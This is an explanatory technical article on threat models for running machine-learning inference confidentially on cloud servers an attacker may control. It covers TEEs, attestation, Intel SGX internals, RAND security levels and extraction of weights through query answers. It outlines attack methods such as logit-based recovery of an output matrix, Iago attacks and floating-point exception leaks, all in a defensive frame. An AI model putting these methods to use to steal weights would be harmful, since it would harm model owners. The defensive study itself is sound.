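# Threat models for confidential machine learning inference on cloud machines the attacker controls

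## Inference on a rented machine and what a threat model must state

Confidential inference means running a machine learning model on a computer whose operator cannot read the model, the data that passes through it, or both. Inference is the use of a trained model to answer a question or produce text. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A threat model is a written statement of who might try to copy the weights, how, and which of those attempts the system should withstand.

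Model owners often put their weights on other people's computers. Some need more GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, than they own. Others have customers who ask them to run valuable models on infrastructure the customers control, including clouds that stay within one country's legal borders, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026). A contract can forbid copying, but the owner has no technical way to enforce it once the weights have left its own data centre.

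We will use one invented example from here on. A company has trained a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights), each stored in two bytes, so the file is 140 GB. The company rents a server with eight GPUs from a cloud provider and runs the model there to answer its customers' questions. An attacker who works at the provider, or has broken into it, has root access to the server, meaning full administrative control of its operating system. The file is 1,120 gigabits, so the attacker can copy it over a 10 Gbit/s link in about 112 seconds at full speed, or in just under nineteen minutes at a tenth of that speed.

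### Where ordinary encryption stops

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, sorts data into three states: at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use by a processor. The company can protect data in the first two states by standard means. It encrypts the 140 GB file before uploading it, so a thief who takes the disk can't read the file, and it sends everything over encrypted connections.

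To answer a question, the serving program reads the encrypted file, decrypts it with a key, holds the decrypted weights in main memory, and sends them across the PCIe bus (the link between processor and GPU) into the GPUs' own memory. The model multiplies its inputs by these weights for every word it produces. The computation therefore needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

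An attacker with root on the host needs no exploit to read a guest's memory. A cloud server usually runs a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The hypervisor allocates memory to its guests and can read whatever they put there. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao), part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes the host's traditional access to guest data as unlimited. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) adds that data is also exposed on the interconnect, and that people with physical access to the machine can read it in both places. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that common serving frameworks keep the weights in large unbroken stretches of memory for as long as the model is up, and read them in a predictable order. An attacker therefore doesn't have to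 search for scattered pieces. The attacker could also copy the decryption key, which passes through the same memory and is typically 32 bytes long.

Homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, works on language models, but very slowly. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to run Llama3-8B, a model roughly a ninth the size of the invented one, on a prompt of 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The first token of the answer took 241 seconds on one Nvidia B200 GPU and 43 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one B200 needs 0.02 seconds, so encryption makes the same hardware about 12,000 times slower. The encoded weights would have filled 112 TB, but a new compression method reduced them to 982 GB. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026)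 reports 366 seconds for an input of the same length on an older H100, almost exactly what *Cerium* took on that chip.

For the company in the example, a bigger problem than speed is that both systems leave the weights unencrypted on the server. They encrypt only the user's prompt because they are designed to protect a user from whoever runs the model, and Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. Encrypting the weights too would require multiplying pairs of encrypted numbers, which takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. A related approach, multi-party computation, spreads the secret over several computers that must keep exchanging messages. *OTRO* (2026) rates both techniques as too slow for interactive serving. Special hardware adds far less overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives a figure under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter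 Llama on Nvidia's confidential GPUs, and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

### Three parties and one protected area

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner holds the rights to the weights, like the company in the example. A firm that adapts an open model to its own data can also be the model owner. The user, such as a clinic that wants a patient's letter summarised, sends prompts and reads answers. The service provider runs the machine. None of the three wants to have to trust the other two, and a good provider wants to be able to prove that it has no access, partly because customers keep asking about it.

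The hardware defence is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine whose memory the host's software cannot read and whose code an outsider can verify. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires that unauthorised parties cannot view the data inside, alter that data, or alter the code. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, the processor normally decrypts data as it comes in from the memory chips, computes on it in plain form, and encrypts the result on the way out, with keys that no software on the host can reach. An attacker with root access who dumps the memory holding the weights therefore gets only ciphertext. Data inside the processor is not encrypted, however, so inference in the TEE still operates on unencrypted weights, as Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) explains.

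There are two kinds of TEE. An enclave, in the narrow sense, holds one program and suits small ones, such as a password checker. Intel SGX is the best-known way to make one. A confidential virtual machine holds an entire guest system; Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP provide these. The company's whole serving stack, with its Linux kernel, Python and GPU drivers, fits in a confidential virtual machine without a rewrite. ANSSI notes that SGX-style enclaves lack GPU support and cope badly with programs that need much memory, so a confidential virtual machine is more or less the only option for 140 GB of weights. In the literature, ANSSI and many others call both kinds "enclaves".

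The drawback of this convenience is what remains in the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the guarantee. The hypervisor is no longer in the TCB, as intended, but the guest's Linux kernel is, and a bug in that kernel can expose the weights just as it would on any other server. ANSSI also points out that cloud providers often insert their own start-up firmware into a customer's confidential virtual machine, so part of the company's TCB may come from the provider it wants to keep out.

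The company can check remotely that the right program is running in a real TEE. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and initial state it has loaded. If an insider adds one line to the serving program that writes the weights to disk, the hash changes. In the next step, attestation, the hardware signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The company's key management service (KMS), which holds the key to the encrypted file, can verify the report and refuse to send the key if any check fails.

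Without that check, the rest is worth much less. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) does not even count a confidential virtual machine as "confidential computing" if nobody attests it. The memory protection may well be on, but the operator could start the same image on an ordinary machine, and the company would still hand over its weights.

### The five parts of a threat model

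The claim "the cloud cannot see the weights" is too vague to test. If a researcher gets the weights out by clipping a probe onto the memory bus, the vendor can reply that the claim never covered physical attacks, and no one can prove otherwise because no one wrote down what it covered. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, defines a threat model as the conditions under which a defence is supposed to be secure, together with the precise guarantees it gives. The guide explains that without a threat model, a security claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

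A usable threat model for inference has five parts. A first draft for the invented company might read:

- Assets: the 140 GB of weights, and the key that decrypts them.
- The adversary's capabilities: root on the host, control of the hypervisor, the network and the disks.
- The adversary's knowledge: all the code that runs in the virtual machine, and the design of the system, but no keys.
- What is trusted: the processor and the GPUs, their makers' signing keys, the company's own code, and a KMS on the company's own premises.
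- What is excluded: shutting the server down, physical attacks, and theft of other copies of the weights, for instance from a backup at the company's office.

Other documents organise this material differently. *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft that the American research organisation MITRE released for public comment, has headings for who the adversary is, its privileges, its motivation, the capabilities it lacks, the protection goals, the assumptions, and what is out of scope. It has no heading for what the adversary knows, and its one remark on the subject, about industrial control protocols, appears under privileges. This gap is easy to miss, and it leaves readers unsure whether the defence depends on keeping its design secret.

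The parts of a threat model matter because changing a single line can determine whether a claim about the cloud is true.

A threat model must state which assets it protects. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian AI company Cohere announced in September 2026 that neither it nor the cloud provider could see what customers send to its Model Vault service. The asset in that case is the customer's data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat confidential data and a confidential model as independent goals that need separate designs, so a system can meet one without meeting the other. The homomorphic systems above are the extreme case, because they reveal nothing about the prompt to the server, which holds every weight unencrypted.

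Changing the attacker's capabilities does more damage, because "the cloud" may mean an employee with root access or the whole firm. ANSSI separates four attackers: another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. It calls confidential computing the only hardware protection on the market against a malicious administrator, but judges it too weak to stop one who mounts a targeted, active attack. It tells users who consider their provider hostile to find another provider or buy their own hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium sets the softer goal of making an attack not worth its cost, and concedes that a state may weigh that cost differently. Both treat the protection as a cost imposed on the attacker, and 140 GB of expensive weights justify spending more on an attack than most secrets do.

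An attacker's knowledge alone can be enough to defeat a design. If the company builds its decryption key into the serving program, the weights are safe only while nobody on the host reads the program file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this file is normally unencrypted, and that anyone who reverse-engineers it will find the secrets inside.

The company may extend its trust for convenience, for example by moving its key from its own premises to the cloud provider's key service, which is cheaper and easier to run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that the provider then essentially has access to the key, even if the access policy forbids it. Confidentiality now depends on the provider's promise not to look. Trust in the chip makers is harder to avoid, and ANSSI found little formal backing for it. As of October 2025, Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security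 products, had no profile that covered this kind of remote execution. Users therefore have to rely on the vendors' documentation and the work of researchers who look for vulnerabilities.

Some exclusions do not put the company's weights at risk. The host can always switch the machine off, for example, but this leaks no weights, and both MITRE and Reshetova and Bilbao leave it out of scope. Physical attacks can expose the weights, and threat models differ on which ones to exclude. In its 2022 analysis, the Confidential Computing Consortium counted simpler physical attacks as in scope, including pulling data from chilled memory chips and listening on a bus, and excluded only those that need long or invasive access to the chip. MITRE's draft excludes all probing and relies on the provider's guards and locked doors to prevent it. If a technician extracted the weights with a probe on the memory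 bus, this would refute a security claim made under the Consortium's analysis but not one made under MITRE's draft, even though the weights would be stolen in either case.

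## Deciding who the adversary is and what it controls

In the company's first draft, the attacker had root on the host and controlled the hypervisor, the network and the disks. People in other positions could also try to steal the 140 GB of weights. In rough order of increasing access, the possible attackers are a customer who sends prompts, another tenant on the same machine, someone with root on the host, someone who controls the hypervisor and firmware, a visitor with a few minutes at the server, a laboratory that can keep the server for weeks, and the maker of the chips.

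### From a customer to the chip maker

A customer sees only the model's answers, but a competitor with a paid account may collect enough of them to work out part of the weights or train an imitation. A customer can also attack the serving program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that parses incoming data could let an attacker run code inside the TEE. The weights are already decrypted there, so hardware isolation wouldn't protect them.

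Another tenant rents a separate virtual machine on the same hardware, which takes little more than a credit card. Tenants should reach only their own resources, but ANSSI notes that one who escapes from the virtual machine may gain an administrator's privileges. GPUs have also leaked data between tenants. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), describes LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let a malicious process read private GPU memory, possibly including model weights. The company in the example rents all eight GPUs, so such leaks matter less to it than to someone who rents only one.

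A rogue employee of the provider or an intruder with a stolen administrator's password may have root on the host. A TEE lets this attacker read only ciphertext, but the attacker can still alter network traffic and disks and change the virtual machine's image before the machine starts.

On many servers, an attacker with root also controls the hypervisor, while gaining control of the firmware usually takes more work. Whoever controls both decides when the virtual machine runs and which interrupts reach it (signals that make a processor stop and attend to something else). ANSSI cites several attacks that used unexpected interrupts to change what a confidential virtual machine did. The provider's platform engineers have this control, and so does the provider itself, for instance when an intelligence service has ordered it to cooperate.

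A maintenance technician may have only a few minutes at the server, but that is long enough to plug a device into a free port. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts this among the basic physical attacks within its scope. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

A laboratory with several weeks can attack the chips themselves, for example with an electron microscope. Hostile providers and states are the most likely to have such a laboratory, and they don't have to smuggle the rented server out of the data centre. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, point out that attestation doesn't show who operates the machine. An attacker could buy a server with genuine chips, run the company's genuine program on it, and request the key. If the KMS accepts any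 genuine chip, it sends the key to a machine that the attacker can take apart.

The chip maker can defeat attestation without breaking the hardware, because attestation relies on its keys. ANSSI groups the chip maker with anyone in the supply chain who can copy the private keys stored in the hardware, and anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier. A state with such keys could sign a report for a TEE that doesn't exist, and the KMS would send the weight key to an ordinary computer. Something similar happened on the web in 2011. According to RAND, intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, issued false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users.

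These positions can be ranked only loosely, because a higher one doesn't always include the powers of those below it. A technician with a probe may have no password, and Intel has no login on the rented server. An attacker who can forge attestation still needs a copy of the encrypted weights, which root access on the host would provide. A threat model should therefore list each capability and state which ones can be combined. According to ANSSI, a user can avoid trusting the cloud provider only if the provider isn't colluding with the manufacturer.

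### Everything outside the TEE

In their June 2025 threat model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover most of these positions at once. They assume that the attacker completely controls every machine in the inference system, including the host that loads the TEE, and every network and storage resource, including the buckets that hold the encrypted weights. They treat an outside hacker and a dishonest employee the same way, so the company doesn't have to guess which administrator might turn against it.

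In these threat models, each party also treats the other two as threats, which affects even who should compile the serving program. If the cloud provider compiles it, the company that owns the model can't be sure that the program has no hidden function for revealing the weights. If the company compiles it, a clinic that sends in patients' letters can't be sure that the program won't reveal the letters.

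The assumption that the attacker controls the machine does not extend inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic list processor flaws, side channels and physical attacks as "systemic risks". They say some of these may be out of scope but don't specify which, so the company defining the threat model has to decide.

### An economic bar

How well the TEE must resist such an attacker is a separate decision. On this point, Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Consortium's aim of making it no longer "economically or logically viable" to break into a TEE. The Consortium acknowledges that no security is absolute.

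If the company claims that nobody with root can read the weights, one successful attack disproves the claim, however expensive it was. A weaker claim is that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile, and checking that requires comparing the cost of the attack with what it yields. Let V be the value of the weights to the attacker, p the chance of success, and C the cost, including the risk of getting caught. The attack is worthwhile when pV is larger than C.

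Suppose the invented model is worth $10 million to a thief. That is modest next to the training costs that RAND cites, $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An attack that costs $200,000 and works half the time would return an expected $5 million, so it is far too cheap to deter the thief. The same attack on a server holding $50,000 worth of data would lose money. Whether a TEE meets the Consortium's criterion therefore depends on the value of what each customer is protecting, even on identical hardware.

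C is also hard to estimate. RAND warns against reasoning such as "this exploit costs $500,000", because a state that has already built its tools pays only the much smaller cost of reusing them. The Consortium names some academic institutions as attackers that may weigh costs differently. Researchers are rewarded with publications, and publishing a method makes the attack cheaper for everyone else.

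Thieves can also steal the weights without attacking the TEE. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. If bribing one of the company's engineers costs $100,000, raising the cost of an attack on the TEE from $200,000 to $2 million does little to protect the weights.

### AWS Nitro and SGX

The choice between similar-looking products also depends on the adversary. Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, and SGX keep different people out, although RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists both with TDX and AMD's SEV. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also group these products together.

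With SGX, the processor keeps the hypervisor out of the enclave, and the attestation traces back to Intel. A Nitro enclave is a virtual machine that AWS's hypervisor isolates from the customer's main virtual machine. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, that hypervisor also provides the enclave's attestation. The risks they list include hypervisor flaws that break the isolation or allow forged signatures, and theft of the hypervisor's private key.

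Nitro therefore suits a company that fears an intruder with root on the company's virtual server, because that intruder can't read the enclave. A company that fears AWS itself has to rely on AWS's assurances. AWS designed the system to prevent operator access entirely and includes this guarantee in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such controls difficult to verify, though a third party did check AWS's. This is decent evidence about ordinary administrators, but much weaker evidence about an AWS engineer who installs an altered hypervisor, or about AWS under a government order.

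An attacker who altered the hypervisor could also try side channels against SGX, but could not simply read the enclave's memory. The Consortium favours hardware protection because it can remove the need for customers to trust service providers and their administrators. With Nitro, customers must still trust the provider. In the running case, the draft gives the attacker control of the hypervisor, so Nitro would depend on a component the attacker controls.

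### What published threat models include

Three published documents show how much threat models differ in scope. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* is part of a reference architecture for running one firm's model on another firm's servers. Cohere's *Security Model* covers the encrypted version of its Model Vault service. Apache Teaclave's *Threat Model* describes a platform for computing on private data in SGX enclaves.

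| | Nvidia | Cohere | Apache Teaclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU | Confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU | SGX enclave |
| Protected asset | Weights, model keys, decrypted memory | Prompts and answers | Private data sent to the enclave |
| Attackers included | Anyone with privileged access to host, hypervisor, storage, network or data centre | Host software, insiders at the cloud provider or Cohere, network attackers | Cloud provider and its staff, operating system, most hardware |
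| Side channels | Excluded | Residual risk | Excluded |
| Physical attack | Excluded | Residual risk where it needs deep access, such as chip probing | Memory and motherboard untrusted; nothing on attacks against the processor |
| Switching the server off | Excluded | Residual risk | Not mentioned |
| Trusted | Model provider's image, administrators of attestation and key release | CPU and GPU hardware, Intel's attestation service, the build pipeline, the user's own computer | Intel and its processors |
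| Extraction through queries | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Only Nvidia names the weights as an asset, so only its document directly answers the company's question. Nvidia promises to protect the weights from data-centre staff who use only "normal platform control", but it excludes physical attacks, such as a technician using a probe. Nvidia's version for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines, has the same exclusions.

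Nvidia also excludes a malicious image supplied by the model provider. This exclusion doesn't hurt the invented company, which has no reason to plant code that attacks its own weights. But its customers must then trust the company, a requirement Pattern Labs and Anthropic wanted to avoid.

Cohere's label "residual risk" is less clear than an exclusion because it means the design leaves some risk, without specifying how much. Apache Teaclave has the widest list of untrusted hardware, but the list doesn't make clear whether an attack on the processor itself would count as a failure.

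### RAND's five security levels

The ladder sorts attackers by their access to the machine. Their money and skill matter too, since an underpaid administrator and a foreign intelligence service could both have root. RAND sorts by resources and defines five security levels for model weights:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers.
- SL2 can likely stop most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
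- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 such operations a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Confidential computing first appears at SL4, although an employee with root is an insider and so belongs at SL3. RAND's measures against insiders are mostly rules for an organisation's own staff, such as allowing access to the weights only through restricted interfaces. The company can't impose such rules on the provider's employees, so it needs a TEE at a lower level than the scheme suggests. From SL3 upwards, RAND also rules out keeping weights on machines shared with other organisations.

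According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of the RAND report, the TEE must include protections against physical attacks for SL4 and SL5. It must also generate the key that encrypts the weights and keep that key inside. The code must be fixed in advance, audited to establish that it doesn't leak the weights, and signed. For SL5, RAND also wants experts to search for undiscovered vulnerabilities, and wants every answer to take the same time to compute so that timing reveals nothing.

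The invented company fails two of these requirements. It keeps its key in a KMS on its own premises, outside the TEE. Its hardware also has no guarantee against physical attack, since Nvidia excludes all such attacks and, according to Rezabek and colleagues, AMD and Intel exclude the sophisticated ones. Guards and locked doors could provide some of the missing protection, but the provider controls them on a rented server.

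RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the best-resourced states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins with requirements that take years to plan, such as constructing buildings and procuring hardware, and a tenant can do little about either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scheme to technical know-how. A TEE cannot stop people from passing on some of this know-how in a brief conversation.

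### Copying a model through its answers

Most threat models for TEEs leave out what a customer can learn about the weights by querying the model. Even a perfect TEE returns correct answers to authorised users, and every answer reveals a little about the weights. The hardware cannot distinguish ordinary queries from ones designed to reconstruct the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require defences against extracting the weights from a deployed model, but their list of attack scenarios does not include queries.

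The most direct result in RAND's 2024 survey is that researchers extracted the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models through ordinary access. An embedding matrix connects tokens with the model's internal numbers. At the output end, such an attack needs only linear algebra. To choose the next token, a model multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix W and gets one score for every token in its vocabulary:

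z = Wh

Suppose the invented model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers in h. An attacker collects the scores for 10,000 varied prompts and puts each prompt's scores in a column of a table. Every column is a combination of the same 8,192 columns of W, so at most 8,192 of the 10,000 are independent. Counting the independent columns reveals the length of h. Factoring the table then gives W, except for an unknown 8,192-by-8,192 matrix that mixes its columns.

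W has about 1.05 billion entries, or 1.5% of the model. The method doesn't recover the other layers, because the model applies nonlinear functions between them. It also needs the scores, and a service that returns only text reveals much less. One token out of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the 1,120 gigabits of weights would take about 66 billion tokens of answers. At 5,000 tokens a second, that is five months of the server's entire output, whereas copying the weights over the network link would take 112 seconds. RAND notes that models still perform decently at four bits per weight, which would cut the five months to about 38 days. Both extraction times would hold only if every bit of every answer revealed a new bit of the weights, and no attack in RAND's survey comes close to that. RAND's experts nevertheless disagreed about full extraction, with views ranging from very easy to obviously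 infeasible.

An attacker may be able to copy a model's behavior without stealing its weights, by training a new model on the old one's answers. This is called distillation. The copy may be worse than the original, but a competitor might find it good enough to sell. A company that excludes attacks through queries from its threat model can therefore lose much of the weights' value even if its TEE is flawless.

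The defences are ordinary software. RAND recommends limiting queries per account at SL3 and above, and the company can also return text without scores. An attacker with root can switch off a query counter on the host or bypass it, so the company should keep the counter on its own premises and have the serving program reject every request that hasn't passed through it.

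## What Intel SGX protects when the operating system is hostile

Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions), introduced in 2015, is a set of processor instructions for running all or part of a program in an enclave. SGX is a good place to start because its protected area is small and its rules are well documented, although enclaves can't use Intel's GPUs. In the threat model that Schwarz and Gruss describe in *How Trusted Execution Environments Fuel Research on Microarchitectural Attacks*, only the processor and the enclave's own code are trustworthy. Everything else may be malicious, including the operating system, the hypervisor and the memory chips.

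The operating system still finds memory for the enclave, copies the program in, and starts and interrupts it. The processor checks these actions and blocks the ones that would break the enclave's isolation.

### Building an enclave

*Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes an enclave's life cycle instruction by instruction. The machine first sets aside a range of memory for enclaves, most of it divided into 4 KB pages. If the operating system reads an address in this range, every bit comes back as 1, and if it writes to one, the processor ignores the write. The memory controller also rejects requests from network cards and other devices, which can normally read memory without going through the processor.

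To create an enclave, the operating system picks a free page and issues the ECREATE instruction. The page becomes the enclave's control record, which will hold its measurement. The operating system chooses the enclave's size and settings, but afterwards no software, including the enclave itself, can access the record. If the operating system could edit it, a malicious enclave could pass for an honest one.

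The operating system then copies the program in, one page at a time, with EADD. For each page, the processor records which enclave owns it, the address the enclave will use for it, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it. The host can choose any free page, but EADD fails if the page already belongs to another enclave. The host also sees everything it copies, so the company can't include its weights or its decryption key in the initial contents, and it should assume that an attacker has read the code.

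Another instruction, EEXTEND, adds 256 bytes of a page to the measurement, so measuring a full page takes 16 calls. EADD adds only the page's address and permissions, so the right code at the wrong address produces a different hash. But if the enclave's author leaves a page of code out of the measurement, a malicious host can replace that page without changing the hash. Costan and Devadas were surprised that Intel separated adding a page from measuring its contents. They suspect that hashing a whole page at once would have delayed interrupts for too long.

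EINIT completes the measurement. The processor compares it with the value in a certificate signed by the enclave's author and won't start the enclave if they differ. Once the enclave is initialized, the processor rejects any further EADD. The host can still change the program and sign the result with its own key. According to Intel's developer guide (2018), the processor records a hash of the signer's public key but doesn't check whether the signer is the right one. The host can also start an enclave in debug mode, which makes most of its memory readable. The signer and the debug setting both appear in the attestation report, so the company has to check them before it sends any secrets.

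### Entering, leaving and interrupting

The untrusted part of the program calls the enclave with EENTER, which jumps to an address fixed by the enclave's author. The host decides when to call, in what order and with what arguments, but it can't jump into the middle of the code to skip a password check. When the enclave has finished, it leaves with EEXIT, which doesn't clear most of the processor's registers, so the enclave's code must erase any secrets from them first.

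An interrupt can force the processor out of the enclave at any moment. The processor saves the register contents inside the enclave and overwrites the registers with harmless values before handing control to the operating system. The host can interrupt the enclave without limit, but it can't read or change the saved state. If a missing page caused the interrupt, the processor reports which page the operating system must fetch but hides the exact position within it.

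When protected memory runs short, the operating system can move enclave pages out to ordinary memory and from there to disk. The processor encrypts each page as it leaves and computes an authentication code over its contents, its intended address and a new 8-byte number, which it keeps in protected memory. When the operating system loads the page back, the processor checks the code and the number, and rejects any page that has been altered, moved to a different address or replaced with an older copy.

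SGX ensures freshness by rejecting old copies of enclave pages. Suppose an enclave keeps a count of each customer's queries. If SGX accepted old pages, the operating system could restore yesterday's page and reset the count to yesterday's value without breaking any encryption.

### Sealed files

An enclave's contents are lost when it closes or the machine shuts down. To keep a secret between runs, the enclave gets a sealing key from the processor, encrypts the secret with it, and gives the encrypted file to the host to store. The processor derives the key from secrets in the chip and the enclave's identity. The host can therefore copy or delete the file, but it can't get the key by running a different program or moving the file to another machine.

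An enclave can seal a file to either of two identities, its measurement or its author. If it seals to its measurement, only exactly the same program can open the file, so even a version that fixes a single bug is locked out. If it seals to its author, any enclave with the same signer and product number can open the file. Each enclave also has a security version number, and a newer version can obtain an older version's key but not the reverse. The host therefore can't use an older version with a known flaw to open files that the repaired version has sealed. But anyone who steals the author's signing key can write a new enclave that opens them on the same machine.

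Sealing doesn't guarantee freshness. If an enclave keeps a query counter in a sealed file, the host can return last week's copy and the enclave will still decrypt it. SGX prevents this kind of replay for pages in memory. Costan and Devadas consider the lack of freshness acceptable for secrets that don't change, such as encryption keys. The same applies to model weights, unless the company withdraws a faulty version and wants to be sure nobody can restore it.

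### What the host still controls

After all these checks, the host keeps four powers:

- It schedules the enclave, deciding when each thread runs and for how long.
- It manages the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into places in physical memory. The processor rejects a translation that doesn't match its own records, but the host can remove a page from the table and notice when the enclave tries to use it.
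- It handles all input and output. An enclave can't make a system call, the usual way for a program to ask the operating system for a file, a network connection or the time. It has to ask the untrusted part of the program to do it.
- It can stop the enclave, or start several copies. Intel notes that two copies on the same machine get the same sealing key, and that the processor offers no direct way to tell their attestation reports apart.

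### Iago attacks

A malicious operating system can use its control over input and output to harm a program without reading its protected memory. In an Iago attack, it answers the program's system calls with values chosen to make the program reveal secrets or overwrite its own data.

For example, an enclave might request up to 4,096 bytes from a network connection, to be stored in a buffer of that size. The host delivers a short message but reports that it read 9,000 bytes. If the program uses that number without checking it when copying the message to a log outside the enclave, it copies the whole buffer plus the next 4,904 bytes of enclave memory, which could include the key to the weights. On an ordinary server, a programmer has little reason to check the number, since a malicious operating system could simply read the key from memory.

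Intel warns developers that a hostile host can attack an enclave in several ways. The host can drop a request to save a file and report success. It can pass the enclave an address that seems to point to outside data but points into the enclave, so that the program overwrites its own memory. It can also change a value in outside memory after the enclave checks it but before the enclave uses it.

An enclave can easily catch some false answers from the host operating system. Its program can refuse a length greater than its buffer, and it can copy outside data into the enclave before checking it. The enclave can't verify other answers by itself because only the host has the information needed to check them. For example, SGX itself provides no trusted clock, so a host that gives the wrong date may get an enclave to accept an expired certificate. The enclave needs an outside source for this information,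 such as a server on the company's premises that signs the time.

### Floating-point modes

A program also depends on conditions that it never checks. Compiled code relies on the processor being in certain modes, such as rounding results to the nearest value. Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could change these modes before entering an enclave (*Faulty Point Unit*, 2022).

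SGX clears the registers when an interrupt forces the processor out of an enclave, but software must do much of the cleaning on entry. Most developers rely on a runtime for this, which is ready-made code that runs before their own. Alder and colleagues studied seven SGX runtimes and found that five, including those from Intel, Microsoft and the security company Fortanix, didn't reset all the floating-point settings. An attacker without root access could change a setting and then call the enclave in the normal way. Fortanix's runtime uses Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, but Rust's checks don't cover processor settings changed before the program began.

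One attack targeted the x87 unit, an older part of Intel processors that does floating-point arithmetic. The attacker could reduce its precision from the normal 64 significant binary digits to 24, or from about 19 decimal digits to about 7. This made an image-recognition network in an enclave persistently misclassify images. Attestation wouldn't reveal such an attack, because the program and its measurement stay the same.

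In another attack, they recovered parts of a network's secret weights. The smallest normal positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is 2⁻¹²⁶, and processors store smaller ones in a special "denormal" format. The attacker tells the processor to raise an exception whenever an instruction receives a denormal number, then sends an input x, which the enclave multiplies by a secret weight w. If

|xw| < 2⁻¹²⁶

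the next instruction to use the product raises an exception, and the host notices that the enclave has stopped. By varying x, the attacker can find the value x* at which the exceptions begin. The size of the weight is then roughly 2⁻¹²⁶/|x*|.

This attack wouldn't transfer directly to the 70-billion-parameter model. The model converts customers' text into numbers from its own table, so an attacker can't choose x freely. GPUs also do most of the multiplication. Still, the attack on accuracy shows that confidentiality doesn't guarantee correct answers, and a threat model that lists only the weights as an asset doesn't cover correctness.

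Microsoft and Fortanix had already released patches when Alder and colleagues showed that an attacker could still replace the results of x87 calculations with "not a number". Intel, Microsoft and Fortanix have since fixed the flaws. A threat model for an enclave should therefore count the processor's settings on entry among the inputs that the attacker controls, and name the runtime and its version as part of the trusted computing base.

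### What Intel excludes

A user called Meysam asked on Intel's forum for SGX's exact threat model. Intel's representative replied that the company had nothing more specific than the material the user had already seen. Anyone who wants a list of what the threat model excludes has to collect it from several documents.

Intel's developer guide states that SGX provides no explicit protection against side channels and that the developer is responsible for dealing with them. Schwarz and Gruss point out that the attacker may control the whole operating system, while the enclave runs with the privileges of an ordinary program. Code that was safe against side channels on a normal server may not be safe in an enclave, because the attacker there can observe much more.

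SGX doesn't guarantee availability either. Putting the machine to sleep destroys every enclave on it, and Intel warns that the operating system may not give an enclave enough time to save its data first. A company that wants to keep its service running needs a second server with another provider.

SGX also does not protect an enclave from bugs in its own code. Intel warns developers that a flaw in any component, including a third-party library, may compromise the whole enclave, and advises them to keep enclaves small for this reason.

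SGX users must also trust Intel. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) explicitly assumes that the hardware has no back doors and that Intel acts honestly during attestation. Outsiders can't confirm the absence of back doors because they can see almost nothing of the processor's internals. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, by Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), reports that Intel stores a copy of a secret root key from each processor and uses it to derive the key that certifies the processor's attestations. Anyone who stole these copies could forge attestations. The original SGX gave Intel even more power, since an enclave could start only with a token from a special Intel enclave. Costan and Devadas found this the most troubling part of the design.

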